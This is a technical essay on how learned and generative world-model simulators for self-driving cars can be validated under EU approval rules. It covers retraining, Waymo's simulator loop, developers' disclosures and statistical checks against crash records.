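The best argument that existing procedures are enough assumes that the manufacturer declares a specific use. Suppose a manufacturer uses generated video only to test whether the car stops for a pedestrian who crosses a dry street by day at 5 kilometres per hour. A pedestrian crossing at that speed is already one of the regulation's standard tests, so the manufacturer can run it both on a track and in the simulator and compare the results. Siemens reports working with the Dutch vehicle authority and the Joint Research Centre to apply every step of the EU assessment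 to automated valet parking, another narrow use. Euro NCAP's *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), from the European car safety rating programme, also requires the simulator to represent a specified physical test, with virtual targets the same size as the real ones.

Oefinger and colleagues argue that existing procedures do not fit generative world models. Engineers can measure a traditional simulator's error because they can check its parts against physics or recordings. A generative model produces futures that nobody recorded, so there is nothing to compare them with. Oefinger and colleagues found that every existing procedure assumes a physics-based simulator. Even the latest document from a standards body, which mentions world models as an emerging technology, has no criteria for accepting their results. The admissibility ladder that Oefinger and colleagues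 propose is meant to fill this gap.

They go too far in calling the error of such a model immeasurable, because a developer can stage an encounter on a track, generate the same encounter with the model and compare the two. But they are right that such tests cover only staged encounters. A traditional simulator has the same problem, although known laws of motion give engineers a reason to trust its vehicle model in untested conditions. Engineers have much weaker grounds for trusting a neural network in those conditions.

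The EU guidance takes a similar view. It includes a four-level scale for how well founded a model is, taken from a 2007 framework by Oberkampf and colleagues. Models based entirely on physics get the highest level. Models that only fit data get the lowest, because they have little or no ability to extrapolate. Most learned traffic models would therefore be at the bottom of the scale. The low rating is a fair warning about unusual manoeuvres, but the scale offers no better alternative for traffic, because no law of physics determines when a driver looks at a phone. The rule-based drivers in older simulators also follow formulas fitted to data.

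Other parts of the guidance, clearly written for older simulators, state that tests run purely in software give the same result every time, so there is no confidence interval to calculate. But a learned traffic model draws its drivers' movements at random, so two runs of the same scene can end differently. The regulation itself handles this better by requiring manufacturers to report how much the results of random models vary and to be able to repeat any run exactly.

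### Retraining

Frequent retraining is harder to reconcile with the rules. The guidance suggests scoring each new version of a simulator by how much it differs from the previous one, with the top score for a nearly identical version and a low score for major changes. A score based on the software's structure would not reflect the effects of retraining, which can greatly change a network's behavior while leaving its structure the same. For example, additional training with CAT-K greatly reduced SMART's collisions in the tests by Chang and colleagues.

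The regulation lets manufacturers carry over results from earlier credibility assessments. For a retrained simulator, this is justified only if new tests show that the old results still hold. A developer can reduce the work of testing by keeping a fixed set of real drives and rerunning only the simulated versions. However, the real drives go out of date when the driving software changes, and developers may end up tuning the simulator to them. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend validating a simulator on different scenarios from those used to calibrate it, so a developer who frequently retrains a simulator needs a steady supply of new scenarios.

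A simpler solution is to freeze one version of the simulator for each safety case. Developers could keep improving another version for training and fault-finding, and would have to repeat the full assessment only before using that version as evidence. This fits existing rules, which require manufacturers to store the version behind each result. It would slow the use of better simulators in approvals, but an authority would know which simulator produced the estimate.

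Fatal crashes are too rare for physical tests to validate a simulator's estimate of their rate, whether or not the simulator is learned. Freezing the simulator's version does not change this. If a manufacturer declares this use, existing procedures require it to acknowledge the limit but give no method for overcoming it.

### What developers have published

The importance of these weaknesses depends on what the results are for. The EU guidance distinguishes four levels of use:

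| Level | Use of the simulator | Credit towards approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developing the car and becoming familiar with it | None |
| 2 | Exploring the car's behaviour and choosing critical tests | Helps to select the tests |
| 3 | Replacing some of the physical tests | Partial; further physical tests are necessary |
| 4 | Replacing the physical tests | Full |

Training and fault-finding belong to the first two levels, while an estimate of absolute crash risk that decides whether a car goes on sale belongs to the highest levels. The guidance also recommends closer scrutiny when a decision depends heavily on simulation and an error could kill someone. Dependence is greatest when there are no real data on the car or a similar one.

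Waymo uses its simulator at more than one of these levels. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three systems that share one underlying model: the Driver, which controls the car, the Simulator, and the Critic, which detects poor driving. The Driver is trained in the Simulator through rewards and penalties. When the Critic finds a problem in real driving, Waymo trains the Driver on better alternatives, tests the result in the Simulator and checks it with the Critic. Waymo releases the new version only after a separate safety review.

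This improves a car efficiently, but it makes the simulator's results weaker as independent evidence. A Driver trained in a simulator can learn to exploit its errors. If simulated drivers give way too readily, for example, the Driver may learn to pull out into small gaps. Testing it in the same simulator would then produce few crashes, because the simulated drivers would give way again. A shared model could also give the Driver, Simulator and Critic the same weaknesses. If it poorly represents people lying in the road, the Driver may fail to recognise them, the Simulator may rarely generate them, and the Critic may fail to detect the mistake.

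Waymo has two safeguards against this. A separate program in the car checks the Waymo Driver's planned path, and the fleet's real driving can reveal problems that the simulator missed. Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replace its driverless miles. On those miles, it reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That record is evidence about the car's safety, but Waymo gives no measured error for the simulator.

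Liu and colleagues also reviewed safety documents from Waymo, Cruise and Aurora, and concluded that these disclosures are limited and that the details of the test procedures are mostly inaccessible. They propose independent testing as the remedy, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion matches Waymo's description of its simulator. Waymo divides hazards into those from the car's design, its behaviour and its operation in service. Outsiders can see from this which kinds of hazard the company considers, but they also need the results to judge whether its simulator is accurate.

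Traditional manufacturers are also still working on their methods. Researchers at Mercedes-Benz and partners have built digital copies of one German and two Swedish test tracks, according to the programme of the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo (2026). They aim to establish a method for assessing the simulations' credibility that combines local comparisons with a structured argument. Test tracks are a favourable case because engineers can check any result by driving the real car on the real track.

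The most informative company results are still those from NVIDIA's paired drives, for which *Sim2Val* reports the number of pairs, the correlations and the remaining uncertainty. A single percentage for realism would be much less useful. If a simulated car ends up 20 centimetres from the real one after 100 metres, a developer could call the simulator 99.8% accurate, but that figure would not measure how often the car detects pedestrians in simulation that it misses on the road. For a risk estimate, a developer should publish how many real failures the simulator reproduced, how many it missed, and how the team chose the drives.

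### Crash records as a check on forecasts

Once cars are on the road, their crash records can test the simulator's forecast directly. The EU regulation comes close to requiring this test. Each year, manufacturers must show that the car's performance on the road is consistent with the safety assessment from before its release, and they must report serious crashes without delay. However, they do not have to publish a simulated crash rate in advance. Doing so would make the comparison much more convincing.

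Such a check works well for ordinary crashes. Suppose a simulator predicts one crash per million miles and the true rate is two. Over 10 million miles, the forecast is 10 crashes, but the true rate would produce 20 on average. A developer who rejects the forecast at 16 or more crashes has an 84% chance of detecting the error and a 5% chance of rejecting a correct forecast. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day at 25 miles per hour, would cover 10 million miles in under a month.

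Deaths are too rare for the same check. In a year, that fleet would drive about 5.5 million hours, and the expected number of deaths at the EU's indicative limit would be 0.55. Even if the true rate were twice the limit, there would be a 33% chance of a year without a death.

A developer with an established fleet can also use its crash record to improve the next forecast. The record provides the absolute crash rate $r$ of the old software, and the simulator only has to estimate the relative change:

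$$r_{\text{new}}\approx r_{\text{old}}\times\frac{r_{\text{new,sim}}}{r_{\text{old,sim}}}$$

If the simulator understates the crash rate of both versions by the same factor, the error cancels when the two rates are compared. Comparing versions is therefore much easier than predicting a crash rate from nothing, and it is probably the best use of simulation for a company with many driverless miles. It also makes the release decision depend less on the simulator.

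The error doesn't cancel if the new software changes the mix of crashes. Suppose the old version has 0.8 crashes per million miles from causes that the simulator reproduces correctly, and 0.2 from causes that it reproduces at a tenth of their real rate. Its real rate is 1.0 and its simulated rate is 0.82. The new version halves the first kind to 0.4 but doubles the second to 0.4, so its real rate is 0.8 and its simulated rate is 0.44. The formula predicts 0.54 crashes per million miles, a 46% improvement, when the real improvement is 20%. The new version would have to drive about 70 million miles before its crash record had a good chance of exposing this error.
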